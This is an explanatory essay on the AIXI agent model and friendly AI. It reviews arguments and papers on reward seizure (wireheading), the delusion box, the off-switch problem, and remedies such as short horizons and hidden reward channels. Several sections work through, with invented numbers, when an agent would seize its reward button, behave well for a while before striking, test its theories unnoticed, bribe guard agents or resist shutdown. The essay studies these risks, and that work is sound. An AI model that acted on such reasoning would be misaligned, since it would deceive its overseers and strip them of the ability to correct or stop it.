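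### Can anyone prove that AIXI is unfriendly?

Nine years after the exchange with Goertzel, a sceptic pointed out online that Yudkowsky had still not proved mathematically that AIXI would do anything evil, and said that such a proof would change his opinion of the field. Another reader replied that this would be hard. It is easy to state formally what AIXI will do, but proving that we don't want it also requires a formal statement of what we do want, which is what friendliness researchers are trying to find.

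The reply is right about a general proof, but a partial proof needs much less. Nobody needs a complete theory of the good to know that everyone dying would be bad. Someone could write an environment program that includes a count of living people, and try to prove that AIXI would reduce the count to zero once it learned that doing so brought more reward. The proof would have to specify a universal machine, and it would not show whether the real world resembles the program.

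A participant in the same discussion gave a more harmless, informal version. Suppose that AIXI gets a high reward whenever its camera shows a happy puppy. If its only choice is whether to follow the puppy around, it will follow it. If it also has a printer and some sticky tape, it can do better by taping a photograph of the puppy over the lens. Someone objected that this was not a proof, because the formalism has no action called "change the input wires". But AIXI can learn the consequences of the actions it does have, and if it expects the most reward from a sequence that puts the photograph in front of the lens, its equation selects that sequence. The two sides could at least argue about a particular formula, which Yudkowsky had not been able to do with Hibbard.

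Yudkowsky had already conceded to Goertzel that some of his predictions could not be formally proved. Whether a particular project ends in disaster depends partly on its programmers' mistakes, which no theorem about AIXI covers.

### When the goal is the only suspect

If a household robot breaks a vase, it may have failed to see the vase or misjudged the length of its arm, and its designers can hope that a more intelligent version will do better. They can't hope for this with AIXI. According to Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, AIXI could to a first approximation solve every ordinary problem that a human or an intergalactic civilisation could solve. The entry compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but necessary for understanding harder cases. Yudkowsky (2015) lists the orthogonality thesis, the view that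 an extremely intelligent agent can have almost any goal, among the ideas that AIXI illustrates.

Hibbard had argued that a superintelligence would certainly not be fooled by microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky answered that people tend to measure stupidity by distance from their own goals, so the machine looks foolish only when we compare what it did with what its programmers wanted. It cannot reject its code as a set of mistaken instructions, because the AI is the code. Early on, the machine could not make microscopic smiles, so no trainer ever marked them as wrong. By the time it could make them, the programmers' frowns would count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

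Yudkowsky recalled another example in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* reproduces. He said Schmidhuber had once proposed a single goal for AI, to increase the compression of data from the environment. Scientists do this when they find a law that summarises many observations, and Schmidhuber thought that art did something similar. Yudkowsky told him that an AI could achieve much more compression by building a device that produces long streams of encrypted 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The streams look random at first, but with the key they compress to almost nothing. Because the flaw was in the goal, neither of them had to discuss how the AI would work.

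An AIXI with a dogmatic prior may act very badly whatever its goal. This argument relies on AIXI being competent, so it applies only to an AIXI whose universal machine gives it a sensible prior.

People who work on neural networks may also worry about "inner alignment", which is whether a trained system pursues the intended goal. Developers train a neural network rather than write a goal into it, and it may end up pursuing something other than what the training rewarded. AIXI pursues reward by definition, so the question hardly arises. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's 2026 defence of AIXI gave this as his main objection to using AIXI in alignment research.

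Wyeth replied that AIXI has to learn how rewards arise, because the process that generates them is part of its environment. If its prior gave too much weight to a malign hypothesis, AIXI might hold a badly wrong theory of its rewards forever, and it could behave much like a network that had learned the wrong goal. He was unsure whether this covers everything people mean by inner misalignment, and it probably doesn't. The deluded AIXI still tries to maximise reward but is wrong about how to get it, while a neural network might not pursue reward at all. This makes AIXI the easier case. If nobody can name a safe goal for an agent that is certain to adopt it, a less reliable way of installing goals will not help.

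### What more computing power can't fix

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He wrote that a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow necessarily from what came before, and that the opponent may do anything.

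Claude Shannon showed in 1950 how a machine with unlimited computing power could play chess perfectly by searching the tree of all possible games. The tree is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. It took 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue, a practical computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

*Unbounded analysis*, an article first published on Arbital, uses this history to distinguish two kinds of ignorance. After Shannon, programmers knew what a chess machine had to do but needed a faster way to do it. Poe did not know what the machine would have to do, so a faster machine would not have helped him. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky said that we are in Poe's position with friendly AI, because even with a computer of unlimited power we couldn't write a program that would be a nice AI.

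Nate Soares defended this approach in detail in *MIRI's Approach*, a July 2015 post on MIRI's blog. He asked readers to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and it may take anything apart to get the carbon. This task avoids the difficulties of human values, yet no one knows how to write the program.

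Soares compared this with a problem solvable by brute force. In it, an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores each answer. A bounded version of AIXI could learn to answer very well just by predicting the scores, without knowing what they meant. A diamond maker has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, but AIXI's hypotheses are programs with no labels on their parts. If the box were breakable, the plan with the highest score would probably be to open it and change the score.

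The same gap appears in the lists of open problems that Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute compiled in 2011. He asked how a transparent architecture such as AIXI could have a utility function over the external world, since a reinforcement learner values only its rewards. He also asked how an agent could keep its goal after changing its mind about what the world is made of, which prior an ideal agent should use, and how an agent could change its own decision procedure despite Löb's theorem. Muehlhauser called the list a first step. Most of the problems still lacked a precise statement, and he considered finding one part of the work.

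One reader worried that progress on these problems would also help people build unfriendly AI, because a good approximation to ideal reasoning is useful for any goal. The reply acknowledged that this was true of several of the problems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They said they would concentrate on tools useful for alignment in particular. They also wanted problems that few others were studying, that allowed immediate progress, and that people could not safely leave to machines. But the agenda still included general topics such as decision theory, so the reader's worry applies to it too.

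Work on idealised agents can go wrong in ways that are less likely in ordinary programming, because nobody can run the code and mistakes may go unnoticed. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of a philosopher who analyses chess by using a symbol for the "ideal goodness" of each move, but never says how to compute it. A theorist might do the same with an agent that can damage its own hardware, by adding a term to its equation for the value of all such effects. If nobody can say how to calculate the term, the theorist has only renamed the problem. According to the article, one warning sign is that the paper was very easy to write.

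Theorists also need some limit on what an ideal agent can do. One sensible rule allows only operations that an ordinary program, given enough time, can approximate as closely as you like. This permits Solomonoff's method of prediction or a search for a proof, but not an oracle that outputs which outcomes are good.

A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* suggested that if a problem seems impossible even with unlimited computing power, the assumptions behind it may be wrong, and the extra power may even make it harder. Extra power can't make it harder to write a safe program, since a program that is safe on a laptop could run on the Jupiter-sized computer and leave the rest of the machine idle. But it might make it harder to find a safe goal, because the laptop program might be safe only because it was too weak to find harmful plans that AIXI would find. So even if no goal is safe for AIXI, there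 may be one that is safe for a weaker agent, up to some level of ability that its designers would have to know.

Yudkowsky argued in his Stanford talk that if an AI would harm people once it suddenly became all-powerful, then in some sense it is already searching for ways to harm them, and they are safe only while the search fails. He thought it was foolish to write such a program. His argument is a good reason to prefer a goal that is safe at any level of ability, but it doesn't show that every other kind of safety is worthless.

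The comparison with chess is also limited because everyone already agreed on what it means to win a game when Shannon supplied the search. Hutter has supplied the search for AIXI, but the definition of winning is still missing. The history of chess shows that theory can come decades before a practical program, but it contains no example of people working out what the goal should be.

### Theory first or experiments first

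Goertzel expected to understand AGI by experimenting with it. He thought mathematical theory would become really useful only when it developed alongside practical work. If that work eventually showed that he needed a theory of morality, he would accept it.

Yudkowsky objected that Goertzel was using experiments to decide whether experiments were enough. He described a programmer who believes that all morality comes from rational self-interest and that AI systems improve at a linear rate. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and corrects it whenever it fails to cooperate. While the AI depends on the programmer, cooperation serves its interests, so everything seems to go as the theory predicts. Eventually the AI becomes intelligent enough to notice that its abilities are not growing linearly and that it could gain more by turning humans into computing material than by trading with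 them. It has also learned about deception, which the programmer had to explain in order to explain cooperation. It offers to design a much better antibiotic if it can experiment with protein synthesis, and a year later it has converted the solar system into computing material.

The story shows how an experiment could give a false result, but not how likely that is. Goertzel said that Yudkowsky had published nothing that would support even a rough estimate. Yudkowsky's most pessimistic conclusion was that nobody would get AI morality right by accident. He agreed that this rested on an unpublished theory of his, which held that a moral AI must contain specific information that comes from human evolution, and that there is too much of it to appear by chance.

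The commenter on *MIRI's Approach* proposed testing AIs for safety long before they are superintelligent, for instance on a population of 100 childlike AGIs. Developers would keep the safest designs as the population became larger and more intelligent. The selfish AI in Yudkowsky's story would pass the early tests, so this plan depends on catching deception while the machines are still bad at deceiving.

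MIRI's post describes a case in which tests could have misled the designers. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without the capacitors that a human engineer would have relied on. If Bird and Layzell had tested the algorithm on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, they would never have discovered this solution. Soares concluded that designers need both tests and an understanding of why a search should find only acceptable solutions.

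In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (January 2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala expected that teams willing to use imperfect rules of thumb would build AGI before the Singularity Institute could implement a perfect theory. They compared the Institute's hoped-for design with AIXI, which researchers had implemented only in scaled-down toy systems. A practical version of the friendly design would also need shortcuts, so a proof about the original would not cover it. The proof itself might be wrong. A cryptography researcher replied with the example of a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

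Fox and Sotala preferred a 40% chance of finding a method that is 40% safe to a 10% chance of finding one that is completely safe. The overall chance of safety is then 16% for the imperfect method and 10% for the perfect one. They recommended working on both.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Fox and Sotala's post that he was not looking for perfection, and that people who think their idea has a 40% chance of working have usually not examined it closely enough to see that it has no chance. His example was an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goal, the chance that the goal survives them all is less than 1 in $10^{400}$. A designer has to find an approach that removes this repeated risk, and someone who is satisfied with 40% may never notice the risk.

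His example is convincing for machines that rewrite themselves in this way, but it doesn't settle what to do if another team is about to finish a different kind of machine. Other commenters argued for several imperfect layers of protection, hoping they would not all fail together. Yudkowsky accepted these layers as a fallback. They might warn a team in time to abandon an unsafe design, but he expected most teams to fix the visible symptom and carry on.

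### From the ideal agent to real ones

Even if theory should come first, it has to help with real machines. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers, including one on how a proof system can reason about itself. One reviewer doubted that this problem would matter in practice, because real agents would probably use rules of thumb and turn to logic only when it helped.

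Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied that if a rule of thumb approximates something that wouldn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. This argument is persuasive only if the rule really approximates the ideal. People trust their own reasoning reasonably well without a theory of why they should, as Soares himself mentioned when he agreed with another reviewer that agents that reason with probabilities would probably avoid the Löbian obstacle. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very intelligent system without understanding its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

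In an appendix to Soares's comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the techniques people eventually use will probably have very simple cores, and that the complicated parts of current results will not carry over to real AI. His example was the off-switch problem, which he explains in his Stanford talk. Suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 for filling a cauldron if nobody has pressed the switch, and 1 for safely suspending itself if someone has. If, to use invented numbers, it has a 90% chance of filling the cauldron and a 99% chance of suspending itself safely, it has a reason to make someone press the switch. If the percentages are reversed, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it.

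One attempted repair adds a constant, here −0.09, to the utility of suspension, so that both situations are worth 0.9. But the robot then acts as if nobody will ever press the switch, so it may as well disconnect the switch. Checking this doesn't require building a robot, and the result applies to a robot of any intelligence that maximises this utility function. Yudkowsky counted even failed proposals of this kind as progress, because people who know about them are less likely to build the same mistake into a real machine.

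MIRI's research did not produce the theory its leaders had hoped for. Yudkowsky and Soares later felt that their past efforts on alignment had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to become MIRI's focus. This shows that asking the right question may not be enough to produce such a theory, though it doesn't refute any of the four premises.

Other critics think AIXI leaves out the hard part of intelligence. Goertzel concluded from Hutter's work that AGI would be trivial without limits on time and memory. A mailing-list post on Hutter's website, in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, makes the related point that any system with finite resources will be better at some complex goals than at others. AIXI takes no shortcuts, whereas a real agent's weaknesses will depend on the ones it takes.

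Soares answered in MIRI's 2015 post that nobody intends to run the ideal algorithm. Deep Blue did not search the whole tree of chess games, but its designers needed the idea of a tree. He added that DeepMind's founders had named Shane Legg's thesis, which develops a theory of universal intelligence with Hutter, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on AGI. This is some evidence that an ideal theory can encourage practical work on competence. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the thesis explains how to maximise a reward but not which reward to choose.

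Wyeth's 2026 defence is more specific about what might carry over. He works on AIXI and warns readers that this might bias him in its favour. He places AIXI about halfway between MIRI's methods and those of machine learning researchers. Like MIRI's models, it can represent an agent powerful enough to defeat humanity, and because it pursues only reward, he thinks it is very hard to convince oneself that it is friendly. Like a modern AI system, it learns from data and then searches for good actions.

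His main argument is about which parts of an AI its designers can see and change. In "assistance games", for example, the AI tries to help a person whose wishes it doesn't know, and that person is a basic element of the mathematical model. Humans have no special status in AIXI's hypotheses, and nobody would know how to identify one in them. Researchers who study the fine structure of neural networks during training may find out how to steer what a network learns without knowing what they want it to learn.

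AIXI's designers could read its predictions and decide how it plans with them, but they couldn't reliably interpret the programs behind the predictions, because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program does. Wyeth thinks people who build neural networks today are in a similar position. A network trained to predict text gives explicit probabilities for what comes next, but tools for examining its inner workings explain only part of how it arrives at them. He also thinks self-improvement now looks more like faster software engineering than a machine rewriting itself by proof, so the Löbian obstacle matters less than MIRI expected.

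The comparison is weaker for networks that were later trained with rewards. They learn how to act without producing an explicit plan that designers could inspect, and Wyeth accepts that AIXI may overstate the access people will have. He also expects results about AIXI to hold for real systems only in the long run, at best. To be useful in practice, a guarantee therefore has to hold despite large errors, and he thinks errors of that size would probably ruin an attempt to teach an AI human values directly. He prefers to aim for a system that does little damage while it repeatedly asks people what they want. Studying AIXI may help find such safeguards, but this is a more limited aim than finding a goal that would make it friendly.

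## When the goal is a reward signal

The simplest way to give AIXI a friendly goal would be to reward it when it behaves well. After every action, a trainer could type a number between 0 and 1, which AIXI would receive as its reward. If helping people always brought the most reward, AIXI should learn to help people.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, accept that this works for weak agents and explain why it can fail for a strong one. An agent that gained control of the keyboard, and could stop anyone from taking it back, could give itself a reward of 1 in every cycle for the rest of its life, whether or not it helped anyone. Taking control of the process that issues the rewards instead of doing the task is called reward seizure, though many researchers call it wireheading. AIXI's only aim is reward, so this would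 not be a malfunction. A written instruction to leave the keyboard alone would not change that aim, because AIXI would receive it as another observation.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

AIXI has to learn from experience what its rewards depend on, and its experience may fit two very different answers. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates this with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the camera's image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

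Two theories now explain every reward the agent has received. In the first, the reward is the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal theory, because the box is some distance from the agent. In the second, which he calls proximal, the reward is the number the camera records. An agent that believes the distal theory can get more reward only by improving the world, but one that believes the proximal theory could also hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

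The agent can find out which theory is right by trying the paper once. The reward will match the number on the paper, not the one on the box, which rules out the distal theory. No experiment will favor that theory, because the number reaches the agent through the camera.

The box is never wrong about how good the world is, so the trainers have not made the common mistake of rewarding the wrong thing. But any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and a sufficiently capable agent may be able to interfere with that process. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that more careful designers could have avoided the problem. Researchers use the term for cases like a boat in a racing game that collected points instead of finishing the race.

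AIXI's prior includes every computable hypothesis, so in the keyboard example it includes the hypothesis that AIXI's reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Cohen and colleagues argue that this hypothesis will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true. It isn't certain to, because two programs keep the same relative odds as long as they make the same predictions. If the program for "reward follows good deeds" is shorter, it remains more probable until it makes a wrong prediction.

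A trainer's typing errors could be enough to make AIXI favor a program that predicts reward from keypresses over one that predicts it from good deeds. Suppose the good-deeds program is 100 bits shorter, AIXI can see the keyboard, and the trainer sometimes hits the wrong key. Both programs need extra bits to predict each slip, but the good-deeds program also needs extra bits to predict that the reward was wrong. Picking out one cycle in a million takes about 20 bits, so roughly five slips would cancel the 100-bit advantage.

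### When seizure pays

AIXI might know exactly how to seize its reward and still not do it, because an attempt has costs and may fail. Suppose that obedience earns 0.9 per step. An attempt at seizure takes 100 steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and succeeds with probability 0.95. After that the agent earns 1 per step. If the attempt fails, it never earns anything again. With $N$ steps left, obedience is worth $0.9N$ and seizure is worth $0.95(N-100)$:

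| Steps left | Obedience | Seizure | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 855 | Obey |
| 1,900 | 1,710 | 1,710 | Indifferent |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,405 | Seize |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the same agent with the same trainer can be obedient or dangerous depending on how far ahead it looks.

If the chance of success were below 90%, the agent would never gain by seizing its reward, however long it lived. Trainers could therefore make seizure less attractive by rewarding obedience more. If obedience earned 0.96, an agent with a 95% chance of success would do better to obey. But an agent with a 99.9% chance would still prefer to seize its reward if it had more than about 2,600 steps left. Trainers also couldn't give the full reward for everything, because the agent would then learn nothing.

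The agent could also wait. Suppose it has 10,000 steps, and 1,000 steps of obedience would teach it enough to raise its chance of success from 95% to 99%. Waiting is worth 900 + 0.99 × 8,900 = 9,711, more than an immediate attempt is worth. Its trainers would see 1,000 steps of perfect behaviour before the attempt.

All this assumes that AIXI already believes the proximal theory. If it is unsure, it can run a test first. With 10,000 steps left, knowing that seizure works would add about 405 to its expected reward, so a test that gives up one step's reward is worthwhile if the proximal theory has a probability above about 1 in 450. If there were a 1% chance that people would notice the test and shut the agent down permanently, the proximal theory would need a probability above about 23%. Vigilant trainers can therefore discourage experiments, at least by an agent that expects them to notice.

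One of the podcast's hosts wondered whether an advanced agent would do something even simpler than putting a piece of paper in front of a camera, such as setting the reward in its own memory to the maximum. Cohen replied that this would not be enough, because people would notice and shut the agent down the next day. To get the maximum reward for a long time, the agent must also make sure that nobody can interfere.

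It would never be completely sure of this. Cohen imagines an agent that could raise its chance of a million years of maximum reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, perhaps by building defences against comets. If failure means losing everything, the improvement adds about 0.9 years of expected reward. That gain is tiny, but an agent that cares only about reward has no better use for its resources. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and Cohen thinks it would be bad for them to lose the competition for it.

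### Hutter's view, and a dispute about it

Hutter had considered this danger by January 2003. He wrote that any AI more intelligent than people could manipulate or threaten its teachers, which he regarded as a general social problem, not one specific to AIXI. He thought AIXI might hack into its reward directly if there were no people to manipulate, for instance if the reward served to keep a robot in working order. But he thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to how most people avoid hard drugs.

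In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and a reward that combined the state of its battery and body with feedback from teachers. He again thought it would probably not take "drugs", because it would die and lose its later rewards, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's paper on delusion. He also said that researchers must rigorously investigate some of the questions about such a robot before anyone risked releasing it into society.

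His reason rules out only careless hacking. A robot that locks its battery meter at "full" and then forgets to recharge will soon stop working, and AIXI would foresee this. But AIXI could lock the meter and keep recharging. Unlike a drug, which damages the person who takes it, a false meter reading doesn't harm a robot that knows the reading is false.

Later in 2012, Yudkowsky replied to Holden Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute. In the reply, Yudkowsky named Hutter as a rare example of someone who had defined his AI precisely enough to realise, after talking to people from the Institute, that AIXI "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". A reader who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, and Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

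Yudkowsky agreed that the denial should be public. He thought Hutter tended to accept such arguments and later talk himself out of them, but allowed that his own memory might be wrong. He remembered fairly clearly that Hutter had answered the concern with a new equation, for a version of AIXI that discounted the future extremely steeply. This version would stay in its box pressing its reward button as long as it didn't expect anyone to disturb it in the next five seconds. Carl Shulman had seemed to confirm Yudkowsky's story, but the conversation Shulman remembered overhearing was with Schmidhuber.

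In his published remarks from 2003 and 2012, Hutter expected AIXI to leave its reward alone, which fits his own account. His later work is closer to what Yudkowsky said Hutter had conceded. According to his 2021 paper with Cohen and Vellambi, once AIXI believes that its reward depends on a key, it would find and carry out any plan that let it take over the world and maximise its reward.

### Six assumptions

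In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne published a more general argument, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. It covers any sufficiently advanced agent that learns from rewards, and Cohen went through its assumptions on Hear This Idea:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
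3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal theory as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments to tell them apart are cheap.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would let it take control of its reward, against human opposition if necessary.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the two theories and learns that the proximal one is true. With the last two added, it also acts on this successfully. AIXI satisfies the first two by definition, provided its universal machine gives it a sensible prior, so anyone who thinks rewards would keep AIXI friendly has to deny one of the other four.

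Cohen says that some of them can fail. A chess program probably violates the third, because "I get a reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than one that involves the Earth, a computer and the people who run it. The program would also struggle to do experiments, since it can only move pieces. But an agent that does useful work in the outside world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal theory takes few extra bits.

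Other critics in effect deny an earlier premise of the argument, that a trained agent must form hypotheses about its reward. Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* and a later essay, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, object to describing a trained agent as wanting reward. One of the hosts explained their view with a breeder who keeps the best dog from each litter. The dogs never learn that anyone is selecting them, so they have no reason to care about the selection.

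Cohen answered that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it can then interfere with that observation. If an agent simply wants to win at chess, he would say it has an enormous bias towards the distal theory, so the third assumption fails. The disagreement matters for neural networks but not for AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

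The host also doubted the fifth assumption, since large and powerful groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it would be very hard. He doubted that a moderately advanced agent would try, because anyone who saw it misbehave would shut it down and it would lose its future rewards. This matches the calculation above, in which an agent with less than a 90% chance of success always obeys. So years of good behaviour by weaker agents would be poor evidence about how a much stronger one would behave.

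Cohen and Hutter concluded, in an article that The Decoder reprinted, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are similarly pessimistic about very capable AI systems that pursue any fixed goal defined by outcomes. They note that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that developers can usually fix the goal. Reward seizure prevents such a fix, because an agent that controls its reward has a strong incentive to stop people from changing it.

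### Shorter horizons

The most direct remedy is to stop the agent from looking far ahead. In the example above, an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps obeys, and it keeps obeying if the horizon moves forward as it ages. Discounting future rewards has the same effect. In the same example, the agent does better by obeying as long as the discount factor $\gamma$ is below about 0.99946, a time scale of about 1,850 steps. The steep discount Yudkowsky remembered would put $\gamma$ far below that threshold.

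But the safe horizon depends on how capable the agent is. If seizure took only 10 steps and succeeded 99% of the time, it would increase the agent's expected reward at any horizon above 110 steps. Designers would have to choose the horizon without knowing what plans the agent might find.

Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world within an hour, so he is fairly comfortable with one that cares only about the next hour's rewards. But he adds that the agent may be able to tamper with the clock so that the hour never ends. The designers should then ask how long it would take to tamper with the clock, which may be much less time than it takes to take over the world.

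An agent with a short horizon, which maximizes only the next hour's reward, can still learn from its whole history. But it can't work towards distant goals, and people want advanced AI systems largely for projects that take much longer than an hour. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter combine the short horizon with a sealed room, so that nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until its rewards are over.

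### Punishing the attempt

In the example, a failed attempt already brings the worst possible result, the minimum reward of 0 forever. Suppose designers allowed negative rewards and gave the agent −1 per step after a failed attempt. Over a long life, seizure would then increase the agent's expected reward only if its chance of success were above 95%, compared with 90% before. With −10 per step, the chance would have to be above about 99.1%. Harsher punishments bring this threshold closer to 100%, but it never reaches 100%, and a successful agent never receives the punishment.

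One of the hosts suggested teaching the agent not to tamper. During training, people could put a piece of paper in front of the camera and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that the message has to reach the agent somehow, perhaps when someone presses a button. The proximal theory then becomes "the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". This theory still fits all the data, and it gives an agent that holds it a reason to control the button too.

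Other AI systems could guard the agent, but Cohen doubts that this would work if the guards also want reward. A much more intelligent agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Designers might instead give two agents opposite goals, so that one gains whenever the other loses. He thinks this would fail as soon as either gained an advantage. His argument against guards is weaker if the guards have short horizons, because reward in the distant future is worth nothing to them.

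### Hiding the channel

Finally, the designers could try to keep the agent from working out how its rewards reach it. They can't remove the proximal theory from AIXI's prior, but they can make it longer. Each new rule about buttons lengthens the proximal theory but not the distal one. Cohen would like someone to study whether designers could make the proximal theory so long that an agent would never consider it.

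The example suggests that the proximal theory might not have to be many bits longer than the distal one to make a test not worthwhile. With 10,000 steps left, a difference of about 9 bits is enough to make a one-step test not worthwhile. With a million steps left, it takes about 16 bits. A 100-bit difference would be more than enough for any ordinary lifetime.

The advantage is hard to keep. Even without running an experiment, AIXI could discover how the rewards arrive from a few typing errors or a faulty camera. An agent whose job is to repair computers or do research will also learn how cameras and keyboards work. Secrecy is therefore most likely to succeed with an agent like the chess program, which learns nothing from its task about the machine it runs on.

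A designer could go further and choose a dogmatic prior, which would keep AIXI following an approved policy and away from the keyboard as long as that policy yielded reasonably high reward. But the designer would first have to write down a computable policy that is good for people in every situation, and could then run that policy directly, without AIXI.

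## When the goal is a utility function

AIXI has a reason to seize control of its reward because reward is all it maximizes. Designers could instead write a utility function into the agent's program, replacing the total reward $r_k+\cdots+r_m$ in AIXI's equation with $u(h)$, a score for the whole history $h$ of actions and percepts. The agent would then compute its own scores, so there would be no keyboard to take over. But the designers would have to decide what the scores depend on.

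### The delusion box

The simplest choice is to score what the agent observes. In 2011 Ring and Orseau tested agents of this kind with the delusion box, an imaginary device that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that is a small program $d$ for the box. If the world sends the observation $o$, the agent receives $d(o)$. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. The box stands for whatever an agent might use to alter its own inputs, such as a piece of paper in front of a camera.

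The agents plan as AIXI does. At time $t$, the value of a possible future history $h$ is

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha)$$

where $|h|$ is the length of the history, $w$ says how much each future cycle counts, and $v_t(ha)$ is the average value over the observations that might follow action $a$. Four agents differ only in $u$ and $w$:

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Cycles that count | Uses the box? |
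|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | The next $m$, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction, otherwise 0 | The next $m$, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of the history | Only the one $m$ cycles ahead | Not consistently |

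The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1. Suppose it could otherwise earn an average of 0.5 per cycle, and assigns probability $P$ to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $0.5P + (1-P)$, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds 2/3.

The goal-seeking agent is the important case here because its utility function is in its own code. It still uses the box because the right observations score as well as real success. If it can fake them in one cycle but needs five to reach the goal honestly, the fake is worth $P/2$ and the honest plan at most $1/32$, so the agent prefers the fake when $P$ is above $1/16$.

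The prediction-seeking agent makes the box print a simple pattern, which it can predict perfectly, but like the goal-seeking agent, it blinds itself by doing so. The reward-seeking agent only has to alter the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world and respond to threats. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also damage the agent's code, a reward-seeking agent with a box may behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then start using the box.

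The knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from a sequence it programmed itself, so it has little use for the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. It behaves as its designers intended, but it values only information and might learn a great deal from harmful experiments on people.

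Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not theorems, and assume that the agents have explored enough to be fairly sure about the box. They add that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box either. Its proofs protect the utility function from change, but if that function depends on observations, using the box increases utility.

### Scoring the agent's model of the world

Bill Hibbard replied that people have goals about things they can't currently see. While he was writing *Model-based Utility Functions*, his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model of the house, so he had a reason to keep that model accurate.

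His agent computes utility in two steps. It finds the most probable model of its history,

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of model $q$. Then it scores the internal states of that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_0(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible record of everything that has happened inside the model, including things the agent hasn't observed.

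Hibbard's example is a world of three bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. In each cycle $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. A fixed rule sets $s$ from the previous values of $r$ and $v$, but the result is wrong 1% of the time. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and its utility is 1 whenever it guesses $r$ correctly. It can also replace what it sees with bits it chooses.

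An agent that watches $s$ always knows the next value of $r$. If it covered up $s$, it would have to predict $s$, and the 1% errors would build up until its guesses were little better than chance. So it leaves its observations alone. The utility function has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because the agent can tell from the record of its actions when its observations are fake.

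This protection depends on the agent needing fresh evidence. In a completely predictable world, an agent with a perfect model would lose nothing by deluding itself, though it would gain nothing either. The protection also depends on the model being accurate. Hibbard's example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and picks it up to dry his hair.

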